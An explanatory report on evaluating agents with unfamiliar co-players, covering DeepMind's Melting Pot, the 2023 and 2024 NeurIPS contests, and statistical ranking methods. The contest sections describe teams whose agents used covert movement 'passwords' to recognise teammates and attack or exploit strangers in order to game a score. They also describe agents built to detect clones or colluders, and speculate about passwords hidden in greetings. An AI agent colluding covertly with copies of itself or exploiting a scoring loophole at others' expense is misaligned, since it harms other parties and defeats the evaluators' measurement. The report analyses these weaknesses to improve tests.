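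The bots also have to behave as intended with focal agents that nobody has trained yet, so the researchers trained at least some of the bots alongside agents that pursued the game's true reward and were likely to resemble future focal agents. Training partners can also shape a bot's behavior. The aggressive bots in the territory game received no special reward for aggression, but they had trained alongside agents that did.

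The researchers tested each candidate bot in 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, some familiar to it and some not, and rejected those that did not behave as specified. These tests do not rule out mistakes in how a scenario combines its bots. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, a copy of the project's release notes, lists a later fix for scripted bots that were wrongly sharing their internal state.

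The most inventive bots test an ability that no existing agent had. In one game, pairs of players can defend a room full of apples, but only if each guards one of its two entrances and neither takes too many apples. The researchers knew from earlier work that agents rarely learn to trust each other like this, so they trained bots with a penalty for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. These bots guard one entrance and eat only from their own half. A focal agent with a concept of trust could cooperate with them, even though the bots have no such concept themselves.

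The method clearly saved human labor, producing about 85 scenarios for 21 substrates, though people still had to invent each behavior and pay for the computing. The suite also covers only behaviors its designers thought of. They chose the bots to be instructive, not to represent any real population, so an agent's average score over the scenarios doesn't estimate how it would do with strangers in general. Most of the bots were also trained with A3C, one of the three algorithms the researchers later tested.

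### The 2021 experiments

A3C was a standard reinforcement learning method, V-MPO was a newer one with strong results in single-agent tests, and OPRE was a method for games with several agents. For each algorithm and substrate, Leibo and colleagues trained one agent per player position, for a billion steps each, and used the group as the focal population. They also trained a prosocial variant of each algorithm, in which agents received the average reward of all players instead of their own. They did not train these variants on zero-sum games, where this average is always zero.

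Two special agents provided reference points. The random agent chose its actions blindly. The exploiters were A3C agents that trained directly on a test scenario for up to a billion steps, which the rules forbid to everyone else. The researchers then rescaled each result so that the worst agent in a scenario got 0 and the best got 1:

performance score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

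The random agent usually scored lowest and the exploiter highest, but not always. In King of the Hill, two teams fight for control of an area. Against one team of bots, V-MPO agents averaged 628, while every other kind of agent, including the exploiter, averaged about −900 or worse. The exploiter faced strong opponents from the start and never learned to beat them, whereas V-MPO agents had trained in self-play against opponents that improved at the same pace as they did.

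In other games, the exploiters' scores show how much an agent could gain by training on the test scenarios. In an eight-player version of rock, paper, scissors, the exploiter averaged 0.66 per episode against bots that always play scissors, while the best regular agent averaged only 0.09. Agapiou and colleagues let researchers train agents in any way except on the test scenarios. But anyone can download the suite, so its co-players are held out only if researchers follow this rule.

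Across all the games, V-MPO scored highest on average, followed by OPRE and A3C. The three did about equally well in mixed-motive games, and V-MPO's lead came from competitive ones. None learned to cook in the two kitchen games inspired by *Overcooked*, where every population scored zero in self-play. But a random agent visiting three competent cooks in one of the kitchens averaged 198.6, almost as much as a trained A3C agent's 211.7. Presumably both were mainly collecting a share of the reward for the background agents' cooking. Comparing each agent with the random agent is useful here because 211.7 on its own looks like success.

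### Why sharing reward made agents worse with strangers

One might expect agents trained to maximize everyone's reward to make good partners. In self-play they often did, but overall they scored lower in the test scenarios than agents trained on their own reward. These are the focal per-capita returns of the two kinds of A3C agent in three games:

| Game and co-players | Trained on own reward | Trained on shared reward |
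|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, self-play | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one agent visiting seven cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, six agents joined by two defectors | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Apple harvest, self-play | 16.1 | 51.2 |
| Apple harvest, fourteen agents joined by two greedy strangers | 16.1 | 16.4 |
| Apple harvest, ten agents joined by six greedy strangers | 16.7 | 5.5 |
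| Clean Up, self-play | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| Clean Up, three agents visiting four that clean | 91.5 | 380.3 |
| Clean Up, four agents joined by three that never clean | 0.0 | 3.5 |

Leibo and colleagues explain the drop as overfitting. Agents that train together on a shared reward learn only to cooperate, because they never meet anyone who exploits them. In the apple harvest, which works much like HarvestPatch, these agents learned to leave enough apples for the patches to grow back, and earned three times as much as agents trained on their own reward. The latter did worse than random agents, which averaged 30.0 because they ate too slowly to ruin the patches. Two greedy strangers among sixteen players wiped out almost all of the shared-reward agents' advantage. With six, the shared-reward agents earned a third as much as those trained on their own reward.

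An agent can also score poorly when no one exploits it. In a stag hunt, two players who both choose stag earn 4 each, a player who chooses stag alone earns nothing, and a player who chooses hare always earns 2. OPRE agents trained on shared reward averaged 41.6 in self-play but only 2.4 when visiting a population that hunts hares, where a random agent got 1.3 and the exploiter 54.4. Their performance score is (2.4 − 1.3)/(54.4 − 1.3), or 0.02. Ordinary OPRE agents averaged 26.4 with the same population, a performance score of 0.47. The agents trained on shared reward probably did worse because they kept choosing stag when nobody would join them.

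The prisoner's dilemma result needs a different explanation, because the prosocial visitor did badly among agents that nearly always cooperate. Part of the gap arises because the main score doesn't count the hosts' losses. The ordinary visitor scored 30.9 largely by defecting on its hosts, which Leibo and colleagues describe as rational in this scenario. But this doesn't explain why the prosocial visitor scored only 5.7, when the same kind of agent averaged 20.0 in self-play. It may have become what researchers call a lazy agent. An agent with a shared reward is rewarded for encounters between other players, so it has less reason to seek out its own.

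In visitor and evenly split scenarios, leaving aside zero-sum games, Leibo and colleagues found that the background per-capita return was higher on average with prosocial agents than with ordinary ones. The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, in which the prosocial agents had never learned to do the work. Income was usually shared just as equally. A training method that seems worse to an agent's owner may therefore often seem better to everyone else who deals with the agent, but Melting Pot ranks methods by the return to the owner's agents.

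In Clean Up, sharing reward helped the focal agents too. In self-play, all three algorithms scored zero when agents trained on their own reward, while the prosocial variants scored 36.9 to 188.6. A player that leaves the orchard to clean gets no direct reward, and others may eat the apples that result. If nobody cleans, there are no apples, so agents have nothing to learn from. With a shared reward, an agent benefits when others eat, so it has a reason to clean. When three free riders joined four focal agents, only the prosocial variants earned any reward. Even the exploiter, which had trained on that exact scenario with its own reward, got zero.

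In all three scenarios where four strangers did some or all of the cleaning, ordinary OPRE agents earned more than prosocial ones, for example 330.6 to 290.7 with strangers that cleaned most of the time. Prosocial V-MPO agents earned the most in self-play, 188.6, but only 13.5 when copies of a single agent filled all seven positions, which suggests that they had divided the work in a fixed way. Leibo and colleagues conclude that to do well across the suite, an agent must balance selfishness and generosity depending on who else is there. The larger differences fit this conclusion, but the researchers trained each method only once per game, so the smaller ones, such as 7.4 against 6.3, may be chance.

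### What version 2.0 changed

The second version grew to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. According to Ecosyste.ms, this version replaced all of the original substrates, scenarios and bots, so scores from the two versions are not comparable, even for games with the same name.

Version 2.0 also added roles, so players in the same game can have different observations, actions or goals. In the berry game, for example, eight players prefer red by default and eight prefer green. Researchers can train agents in every role in advance, but they don't know which combination of roles a test will use. Roles make the games more like real markets, where buyers and sellers have different options.

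Many of the new scenarios require an agent to find out what kind of partner it has. In Coins, two players each have a color and earn 1 for any coin they pick up, but when a player takes a coin of the other's color, the other player loses 2. If its partner always cooperates, an agent scores highest by taking every coin. But some partners retaliate after the agent takes one coin of their color, and others after it takes three within 150 steps. With these partners, the agent scores highest by taking only coins of its own color. In another scenario, an agent has eight boat races to find the one good rower among five possible partners.

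Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per substrate instead of once, and the ranking changed. A3C, now called ACB, moved from last place to first, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. They attribute this mainly to PopArt, a component that adjusts for the very different sizes of rewards in different games. Only V-MPO had it in 2021, but all three algorithms had it in 2022. This explanation is uncertain because the scenarios, the computing set-up and the tuning had also changed, but it suggests that V-MPO's earlier lead was due more to PopArt than to how well the algorithm learns to deal with strangers. The finding about shared reward held up better. Prosocial agents again did worse overall but better in Clean Up, and they also did better in several other games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

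The reference points were less reliable than they looked. The exploiter did no better than a random agent in 16 scenarios, and the researchers found a stronger replacement for only five of those. Where both ends of the scale are that low, ordinary agents get high performance scores without achieving much. In Coins, the random agent's result was so negative that every trained agent scored well by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In one set of kitchen scenarios, the random agent did best because, unlike the trained agents, it stayed out of a competent cook's way.

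Version 2.0 includes all five kitchen layouts that Carroll and colleagues used and, following Strouse and colleagues, tests agents with both skilled and half-trained partners. Earlier work on these kitchens had given agents extra rewards for intermediate steps during training. Agapiou and colleagues left these out to treat all games alike, and their agents rarely discovered how to make soup. This is another reason the kitchen scores are low, and it makes them poor evidence about how well reinforcement learning agents can cooperate with strangers in a kitchen.

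Google DeepMind's *dm-meltingpot*, the project's page for version 2, repeats the 2021 aims of doing well across social situations and with unfamiliar individuals, but omits the universalization test of what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. This omission matters for a company whose product might come to dominate a market.

Some researchers have used the suite's games without its held-out co-players. *CoDreamer* (2024), which presents a method for communicating agents, reports results on four substrates but omits the test scenarios because its subject is cooperation rather than generalization. Its scores therefore measure self-play, which the suite was designed to move beyond. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses three of the games, including Clean Up, to check whether a method for giving game characters distinct personas carries over to a new world. A 2023 contest did test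 entries with unfamiliar co-players, in 51 held-out scenarios. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), the organizers scaled the results using the range of the version 2.0 baselines, so a weak exploiter or an unusually bad random agent in those baselines could also distort the contest results.

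## What two public contests showed, 2023–2024

A public contest tests an evaluation harder than a laboratory's own experiments do, because entrants want to win and will use whatever the scoring rule allows. Researchers have run two such contests with held-out co-players, one in 2023 for agents in Melting Pot and one in 2024 for language agents. Both were part of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and shared many organizers.

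### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first contest attracted over 600 people in more than 100 teams. The organizers wanted to promote what they call cooperative intelligence, the skill of reaching one's own goals while making others better off, across many environments and kinds of co-players.

They chose four mixed-motive substrates: Clean Up, the sixteen-player berry game, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma and Territory: Rooms. In the prisoner's dilemma, players collect items that stand for cooperating or defecting before they interact. In Territory: Rooms, nine players each start in their own room and earn reward from the walls they claim. They can also break through walls and shoot other players, removing them for the rest of the game.

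Teams could create their agents in any way they liked, with a separate population for each substrate. The contest had three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per submission | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | all 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

During the ten-day practice phase, teams saw their scores on 12 held-out scenarios and could adjust their agents. They never saw the background agents' code, but those 12 scenarios made up almost a quarter of the final test, so only the other 39 were new. Each team could also enter up to three submissions in the final and count the best one, which favors teams whose submissions vary a lot.

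### A winner written by hand

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a set of rules for each substrate instead of training its agents, and improved the rules by watching how they performed. Trivedi and colleagues think this worked because people can easily understand these games, and that trained agents might have had the advantage in more complicated ones.

Many of the rules depended on telling focal agents from background agents. The contest allowed no messages between agents, so Marlshmallows used actions as signals. In Territory: Rooms, every focal agent began with the same sequence of turns and shots from the beam that claims walls, so a neighbor that did anything else had to be a background agent. Later in the game, two players that saw each other for the first time had to fire the beam to identify themselves as focal agents. A focal agent had only eight other players to signal to,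 so the rules classed any player that fired the beam more than eight times as a background agent. Focal agents took walls only from background agents and attacked those within reach.

In Clean Up, the agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest went to eat apples. One cleaner would leave for the orchard if it had recently seen at least two other players in the water, and the other would leave if it had seen three. The focal agents could therefore leave the cleaning to strangers when strangers were doing it.

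The winning rules had no password for the prisoner's dilemma. The agents preferred to collect the items that represent defection, no matter whom they were about to meet. When the organizers later estimated the abilities of eight entries, the overall winner ranked last in this game.

Other leading teams tried to recognize their own agents. The team monkey_king had its agents line up in Clean Up and divided the work according to how many teammates had arrived. The team rookie wanted its agents in the berry game to turn blue, an unpopular color, so that they could identify each other. The team had mixed up the codes for red and blue, discovered the mistake on the last day, and did badly in that game. MeltingTeam believed that the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against strangers. It couldn't find a way to use the images to tell them apart,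 so it trained agents to cooperate with everyone.

### How the scoring rule allowed this

In one video the organizers analyzed, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. The ranking rewarded this because it used the focal per-capita return, which excludes what background agents earn.

Suppose three players each hold a third of the territory. Two focal agents remove the background player and split its share, so the focal average rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The average over all three players is still 1/3, so a ranking by total reward would not have penalized the attack either. Only the background return shows the harm, falling from 1/3 to zero.

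Attacking first can be sensible when the visitor is an aggressor, as in one of this game's public scenarios. But the winning rules also treat the visitor as a target in another public scenario, where it does nothing.

This kind of recognition also undermines resident mode, because a group that identifies and removes the strangers is soon back in self-play.

Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low ones, and that this pattern was strongest for hand-written rules. The organizers had picked scenarios in which an agent could do well while also promoting social welfare, but the scoring rule didn't require agents to promote it, and some teams found it easier to do well at the background agents' expense.

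The organizers drew three lessons:

1. Hand-coded rules overfitted to the focal score more than learned policies did. The organizers had assumed that trained agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not allowed for people who would program agents to do so.
2. Ranking teams on each substrate separately would have prevented a team from winning on the strength of a few. The final scenarios may also have been too similar to the public ones, so a more varied set would have helped.
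3. Using several measures of social welfare would have done more to discourage antisocial strategies.

The second lesson is that averaging scores across substrates let a team make up for poor results in some with large margins in others. A score of 1.0 meant matching the best baseline, and scores could go higher. A team that scored 2.2 and 1.8 in two substrates and 0.3 in the other two would average 1.15, beating a team that scored 1.1 in all four. The top two teams had uneven records of this kind. If the contest had instead added up each team's rank in each substrate, a large margin in one game would have counted no more than a narrow one.

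The first lesson may not hold as learning algorithms improve. An agent trained only in self-play has no strangers to exploit, but one trained among strangers earns more if it can recognize its teammates. A good enough algorithm could therefore discover a password for identifying teammates without anyone programming it.

### How Concordia moved the test into language

For the 2024 contest, the organizers switched from Melting Pot's image-based games to Concordia, a software library in which agents read and write English. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, took its central idea from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons and Dragons, where one player, the game master, describes the world and decides what happens in it. In Concordia, this role goes to a special agent, which uses a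 language model and ordinary code. A turn works roughly as follows:

1. The game master tells each agent what it can observe.
2. Each agent describes what it is trying to do, for example make breakfast or offer a price.
3. The game master decides whether the attempts succeed, resolves any conflicts between them, and writes down what happened.
4. It updates the quantities that the experiment tracks. In an economic simulation, it might record how much money each agent has and stop an agent from spending more than that.

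An agent's full history would be too long for the language model to read at every turn, so the scaffold stores it as memories and retrieves the relevant ones. It then assembles a short text from components that cover, for example, the agent's identity, plans or finances. Vezhnevets and colleagues based their approach on a theory that people usually decide how to act by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person would do there.

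A language-model game master can handle almost any action an agent can describe, so the designer doesn't have to list the possible moves in advance. But it is less reliable than Melting Pot's game program, which applies the same rules to every move. The language model may misjudge an action or favor one that is better phrased.

Vezhnevets and colleagues designed Concordia largely to simulate human societies and acknowledged that researchers had no agreed standard for judging when such simulations carry over to real life. A contest between agents partly avoids this problem because it doesn't have to predict what people would do, though it still has to apply its own rules consistently. After the contest, *Google DeepMind releases Concordia library v2.0*, by Vezhnevets and Leibo, presented an updated version whose stated purposes include AI evaluation.

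### Designing an agent behind a veil of ignorance

*The Concordia Contest* (NeurIPS) explains that the organizers expected personalized language agents to become common and to need to cooperate with many different people and machines. This time, each team had to submit a single agent for all scenarios. Smith and colleagues describe the teams as working behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for choosing a society's rules without knowing your own place in it. The teams didn't know the exact setting of the final scenarios, who the co-players would be, or which character their agent would play. Each character had its own memories, personality and social position.

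The contest used five text substrates. Before it began, the organizers gave each one tags for the abilities they thought it would require:

| Substrate | What happens | Capability tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then choose moves in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt | discouraging antisocial behavior, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favorite pubs try to end up in the same one, though a pub may be closed | coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
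| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices | negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning | discouraging antisocial behavior, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | Two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance, and their elders need the support of other villagers | negotiation, persuasion |

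Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small 9-billion-parameter language model from Google. Teams submitted only the scaffold, and the rules limited how often it could call the model at each step. These rules kept costs down and prevented richer teams from winning with a better model. They also meant that differences between entries came from their scaffolds.

The final scenarios were less hidden from teams than the word "veil" suggests, because they used the same five substrates as the public ones. The time, place, number of players and co-players changed. A team could therefore prepare for haggling in general, but not for a particular market and set of merchants.

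The organizers also tried to fix the weakness that the 2023 winners had exploited, by choosing scenarios in which an agent does well only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain. The background agents followed recognizable human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do. Some final scenarios included uncooperative populations, to test whether agents could protect themselves. But the ranking still used the agents' own returns, so the third lesson of 2023 influenced the choice of scenarios more than the scoring.

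### The 2024 results

The contest drew 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. Scores were scaled so that 0 was the lowest theoretically possible score in each scenario and 1 was the highest. The mean score over the 14 held-out scenarios was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. In one scenario the average was close to 0.9.

Scores on this scale are easier to compare across scenarios than Melting Pot's, which depend on how well the baselines did. But even a perfect agent might fall well short of the theoretical maximum with stubborn co-players, so 0.426 doesn't mean that the agents found 43% of the available cooperation. Training an exploiter directly on the test scenario, as Melting Pot does, would give some idea of how much was achievable.

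The organizers also entered their own agent, called the rational agent, as a baseline. Only five entries did significantly better than it. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a results page from March 2025, reports that 15 submissions beat the highest baseline. The two figures are compatible because 15 of the 25 entries finished above the rational agent in the Elo ranking, but most of them by margins small enough to be chance. Under the usual Elo formula, the top entry, with 1,588 points, would outscore the rational agent, with 1,477, about 65% of the time.

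The best entries then played each other. Smith and colleagues refer to five finalists in some places and six in others. The tables in their appendix list six agents, but one is the rational agent, so five teams reached the final. These are the Elo ratings before and during it:

| Agent | Approach | Rating in the main evaluation | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | Looks for common ground while keeping its own expected profit in mind | 1,564 | 1,561 |
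| fluffyagent_v16 | Builds a model of the situation and the other agents, then reasons about it as a trusted adviser would | 1,577 | 1,538 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | Gives each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picks the lowest | 1,562 | 1,533 |
| super_agent | Considers what each co-player is thinking, and avoids risk | 1,566 | 1,476 |
| Rational agent | Organizers' baseline | 1,477 | 1,459 |
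| MegaMind | Chooses from several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents | 1,588 | 1,433 |

MegaMind came first in the main evaluation and last in the final, below the baseline it had beaten. Four other ranking methods also put it first or second in the main evaluation, so its high place there wasn't a quirk of Elo. In the final, three alternative methods raised it only to fourth. Its way of countering opponents may have worked better against the organizers' co-players than against strong rival entries. The final may also have been too small to rank the agents reliably.

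The rank of the eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, before the final depended heavily on the ranking method. According to the appendix's text, the agent was never in the top five before the final, but the appendix's tables place it fourth by Elo, second by Copeland's method (which counts head-to-head wins), and thirteenth by an experimental method. A buyer looking for the best agent would have received different advice depending on the co-players and how the tester combined the results.

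### What the capability tags can explain

Smith and colleagues used the tags to find out what made some scenarios difficult. They estimated that five of the eight each lowered an average agent's expected score by between ten and twenty percentage points:

- persuasion
- convention following
- negotiation
- discouraging antisocial behavior
- coordination

Calculation, hidden information and social networks are not on this list. Agents did worse when a scenario called for cooperative skills, which the organizers take as a sign that the contest measures cooperation. They had fixed the tags in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

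Still, five substrates are too few to separate eight abilities. Coordination, hidden information and social networks appear only in Pub Coordination. If every scenario carried all the tags of its substrate, the data can't show which of these three made that substrate difficult. Similarly, any penalty for convention following could be due to something else about Reality Show. The substrates may also have been difficult for reasons largely unrelated to cooperation, such as long instructions that confused a small model.

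Both contests also used tags to build capability profiles, which estimate an agent's separate abilities from its scores. The method, called a measurement layout, compares an agent's ability aₖ with the scenario's demand dₖ for each capability k. Leaving out a term for noise, it predicts

performance = Πₖ 1/(1 + e^−(aₖ − dₖ))

If an agent exceeds two demands by one unit each, both factors are 0.73 and the predicted score is their product, 0.53. If it exceeds one demand by one unit and falls one unit short of the other, the predicted score drops to 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. Because no factor can be larger than 1, an agent that can't defend itself can't make up for it by bargaining well.

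For the 2023 contest, this method showed strengths and weaknesses that the overall ranking did not. The winner scored well on visiting, defense and flexibility but was weak in the prisoner's dilemma. One entry that ranked low overall was the best of the eight in the berry game. The profiles also predicted scores in scenarios left out of the analysis better than each team's average did, with a mean squared error of 0.025 instead of 0.042. A standard machine-learning model was more accurate, with an error of 0.012, but it doesn't produce such profiles.

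In 2024, the strongest entries differed from the rational agent mainly in persuasion, and the weakest were poor at discouraging antisocial behavior. These profiles need more caution because Smith and colleagues kept only tags that went with lower scores, so the profiles can't show what agents find easy. They also published profiles only for agents whose scores the method predicted fairly well. For some of the others, every model they tried did worse than guessing the agent's average score.

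The organizers also asked a language model to describe how agents behaved, and at least one of its descriptions was odd. In a haggling match, an agent playing the merchant Maeve Parsnipvale told a buyer that she had paid two coins for each apple, then offered them for one and a half coins each, and later for one and a quarter. The language model described her as patient, adaptable and cooperative, without mentioning that she was either selling at a loss or bluffing about what she had paid.

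### Why scores fell after development

Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher in the development phase than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. If so, the low scores don't show how well language models could cooperate at best. Overfitting is plausible because teams followed the leaderboard closely and adjusted their agents to imitate the leaders. Some teams gave their agents obscure names to make copying harder.

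Scores can also fall without overfitting to the scenarios. A team that tries many versions and keeps the highest scorer will tend to keep one that was lucky, and that version will probably score lower when tested again. Participants also complained that the organizers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which made earlier scores a poor guide to later ones. Smith and colleagues don't report the size of the drop, so it isn't possible to say how much each cause contributed.

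The small model was also a problem because agents sometimes lost track of their goals or produced irrelevant text, and participants often saw an agent say one thing and do another. In a survey of 20 teams, those that rated their programming skills highly tended to place better (a correlation of −0.81 with rank, where first place is 1), while machine learning skill had almost no correlation with rank (−0.10). The contest therefore probably tested, in part, how well teams could build a scaffold that kept an unreliable model on task. Results with Gemma 2 9B are weak evidence of how the much stronger models released since then behave with unfamiliar partners.

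### What each contest fixed and what it left open

| | Melting Pot, 2023 | Concordia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What a team submitted | A population for each of four substrates | One scaffold for five substrates |
| What was the same for everyone | Game rules, observations and available moves | Language model and limits on calling it |
| What stayed hidden | 39 scenarios completely, 12 partly | Settings, characters and co-players in 14 scenarios |
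| Who decided the outcome of an action | A game program | A language model acting as game master |
| What a team could exploit | Reward that didn't count strangers, and a few strong substrates | Familiar substrates, a public leaderboard, and possibly the referee's judgment |

The 2024 contest fixed the language model so that scaffolds could be compared fairly. But a company deploying an agent buys the model and scaffold together, and the best scaffold for Gemma 2 9B may be unnecessary or even harmful with a stronger model. The 2023 contest let entrants choose their method, and its organizers did not expect that simple rules could beat every trained agent by exploiting the score.

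Requiring one agent for all substrates made it harder to write separate tricks for each game, but at least two teams in 2024 still built agents that tried to recognize certain co-players. Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy when it found them. Secret AIgent tried to detect clones of itself so that they could cooperate. They placed 23rd and 20th in the main evaluation, so recognition gave them no obvious advantage, perhaps because the model was too weak to do it reliably.

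Agents in future tests could use passwords to recognize their own kind. The 2023 rules banned messages, but teams still invented passwords made of movements. In Concordia, agents talk as part of the game, so they could hide a password in an ordinary greeting. To find out whether agents treat strangers worse than their own kind, a tester could give some background agents the same greeting and compare their earnings with those of the other background agents.

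## What a score against sampled partners can guarantee

The 2023 contest scored its finalists on 51 held-out scenarios, and the 2024 contest used 14. A company choosing an agent wants to know how the agent will perform with co-players that appeared in neither contest. A tester can estimate this statistically, but only by drawing the test co-players at random from the population that the agent will later meet.

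### How many partners a tester needs

Suppose that an agent's score with any partner lies between 0 and 1, that the tester draws n partners independently from one population, and that the agent doesn't change during the test. An inequality published by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1963 limits the chance that the average score in the test differs by ε or more from the average over the whole population:

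P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for the usual 95% confidence, and solving for ε gives a margin of error of √(ln 40 / 2n), or about 1.36/√n. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many partners.

Sometimes the tester cares about failures, such as collisions, rather than the average score. If the agent fails with a fraction f of the population, the chance that it fails with none of n randomly drawn partners is (1 − f)ⁿ. For 300 partners, this chance falls below 5% once f exceeds about 1%. A tester who sees no failures with 300 partners can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails with at most about 1% of the population.

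| Partners drawn | Margin of error for the average score | Highest plausible failure rate if none failed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.36 | 19% |
| 51 | 0.19 | 5.7% |
| 300 | 0.08 | 1.0% |
| 738 | 0.05 | 0.4% |

Hoeffding's inequality holds however the scores are distributed, so it is conservative. If scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1, about 16 partners give a margin of 0.05 under the usual normal approximation. But the tester has to know that the spread is that small, and a sample of 16 could easily miss a rare partner with whom the agent does terribly.

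Contests need larger samples than tests of a single agent, because the highest of many scores is probably partly due to luck. The inequality requires 1,382 partners instead of 738 for the scores of all 25 final entries in the 2024 contest to be within 0.05 of their true values at once.

### Why more games with the same partners don't help

Playing more games with a partner gives a more precise score for that partner but no information about partners outside the sample. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 with 80% of the population and 0.1 with the other 20%, for a true average of 0.74. In a test with 14 randomly drawn partners, there is a 4.4% chance that all of them come from the easier group. The tester would then measure about 0.9, and a thousand more games with each partner would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 0.74.

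With n partners and m games each, the variance of the average score is

σ²(between partners)/n + σ²(between games)/(nm)

More games per partner shrink only the second term.

In the 2024 contest, for example, the mean score had a reported standard error of only 0.005, although one of the 14 scenarios averaged about twice the overall mean. Even if the other 13 had all averaged the same, treating the 14 scenarios as a random sample would have given a standard error of about 0.036, seven times the reported figure. The reported figure must therefore leave out the uncertainty about how agents would do in other scenarios.

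The organizers of both contests also designed their scenarios by hand instead of drawing them at random from a wider population. The margins of 0.19 and 0.36 in the table are what 51 and 14 random draws would have given, so they aren't guarantees for the contests. But a designer can deliberately include a rare, dangerous co-player that a random sample of 50 would probably miss.

A company could get closer to a random sample by drawing partners from records of the agents its own agent has dealt with. The guarantee would hold only while the mix of agents stayed the same. If many of them ran on one popular language model, a new version of that model could change them all at once.

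### How copies of one agent change a ranking

A ranking can also change when the tester adds agents that are not meaningfully new. Suppose agents play rock, paper, scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. In a pool with one agent that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, each averages 0. If the tester adds two copies of the rock agent, paper wins three times, ties once and loses once against the five agents in the pool, including itself. Its average rises to 0.4 and that of scissors falls to −0.4, although no agent has become better or worse.

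*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that Elo ratings have the same problem. A developer can raise an agent's rating by entering many copies of an agent it beats. Elo also gives each agent a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Such cycles occur among real programs. In match data for Go programs, one version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to the data gave the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues identified the favorite correctly in all three by giving each program two extra numbers to describe its place in such cycles.

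### Nash averaging

Their remedy for copies is Nash averaging, which weights the agents in the pool by solving a game about the results. Two imaginary players each choose a mixture of agents, and each tries to choose one that beats the other's. The method then works as follows:

1. Find a mixture that no other mixture beats on average. This is a Nash equilibrium of the imaginary game.
2. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
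3. Rate each agent by its average result against that mixture.

With one agent of each kind, the mixture gives rock, paper and scissors a third each. If there are three copies of rock, each copy gets a ninth, so rock's total is still a third. Paper's rating is 3 × 1/9 − 1/3 = 0, the same as without the extra copies.

The same idea works for agents and tasks, with one imaginary player choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks that are hardest for them. Balduzzi and colleagues used this approach to reanalyze published scores for 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs had appeared better than people partly because the collection had many games that suited programs and few that tested specifically human skills.

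Under Nash averaging, a small change in the data can cause a large jump in the ratings. In one example, three agents are tied at 0 until the first agent's advantage passes a threshold. The second agent then drops at once to −1.5 on the method's log-odds scale, which corresponds to winning about 18% of its matches against the first. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may judge agents on only a few tasks even when data is plentiful, and gives the tester no way to make important tasks count for more.

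The guarantee that copies have no effect also applies only to two-player zero-sum games and to tables of agents and tasks. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), which proposes a more general method, earlier extensions to games with more players or partly shared interests lacked this guarantee. Most games in Melting Pot and Concordia are of that broader type.

Copies should sometimes count toward the score. If 60% of the agents that a company's agent will meet run on the same model, those copies should carry 60% of the weight. Nash averaging is useful when the pool depends on who happened to enter or which agents were easy to build. When the tester knows which partners the agent will meet and how often, an average weighted by those frequencies measures more directly how well the agent will do.

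### Ranking agents from incomplete results

These methods assume that the tester knows how well each pair of agents does together, but results are noisy and some pairs may never have played. In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) calculated how many games are enough. They used α-Rank, a ranking method that also works for mixed-motive games with many players. It models a population whose members tend to switch to agents that earn more, and ranks each combination of agents by the share of time the population spends in it over the long run.

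In the version of α-Rank where the population always switches to the better earner, the ranking is exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ if each combination plays more than

(8M²/Δ²) ln(2SK/δ)

games. Payoffs lie between −M and M, Δ is the smallest difference between any two payoffs that have to be compared, S is the number of combinations and K is the number of players.

For ten agents in a two-player game, with payoffs from −1 to 1 and a smallest difference between payoffs of 0.1, reaching 95% confidence takes about 7,190 games for each of the 100 combinations of agents. Halving the smallest difference quadruples the number of games. If two payoffs are exactly equal, no procedure that chooses its next match from earlier results is guaranteed to finish.

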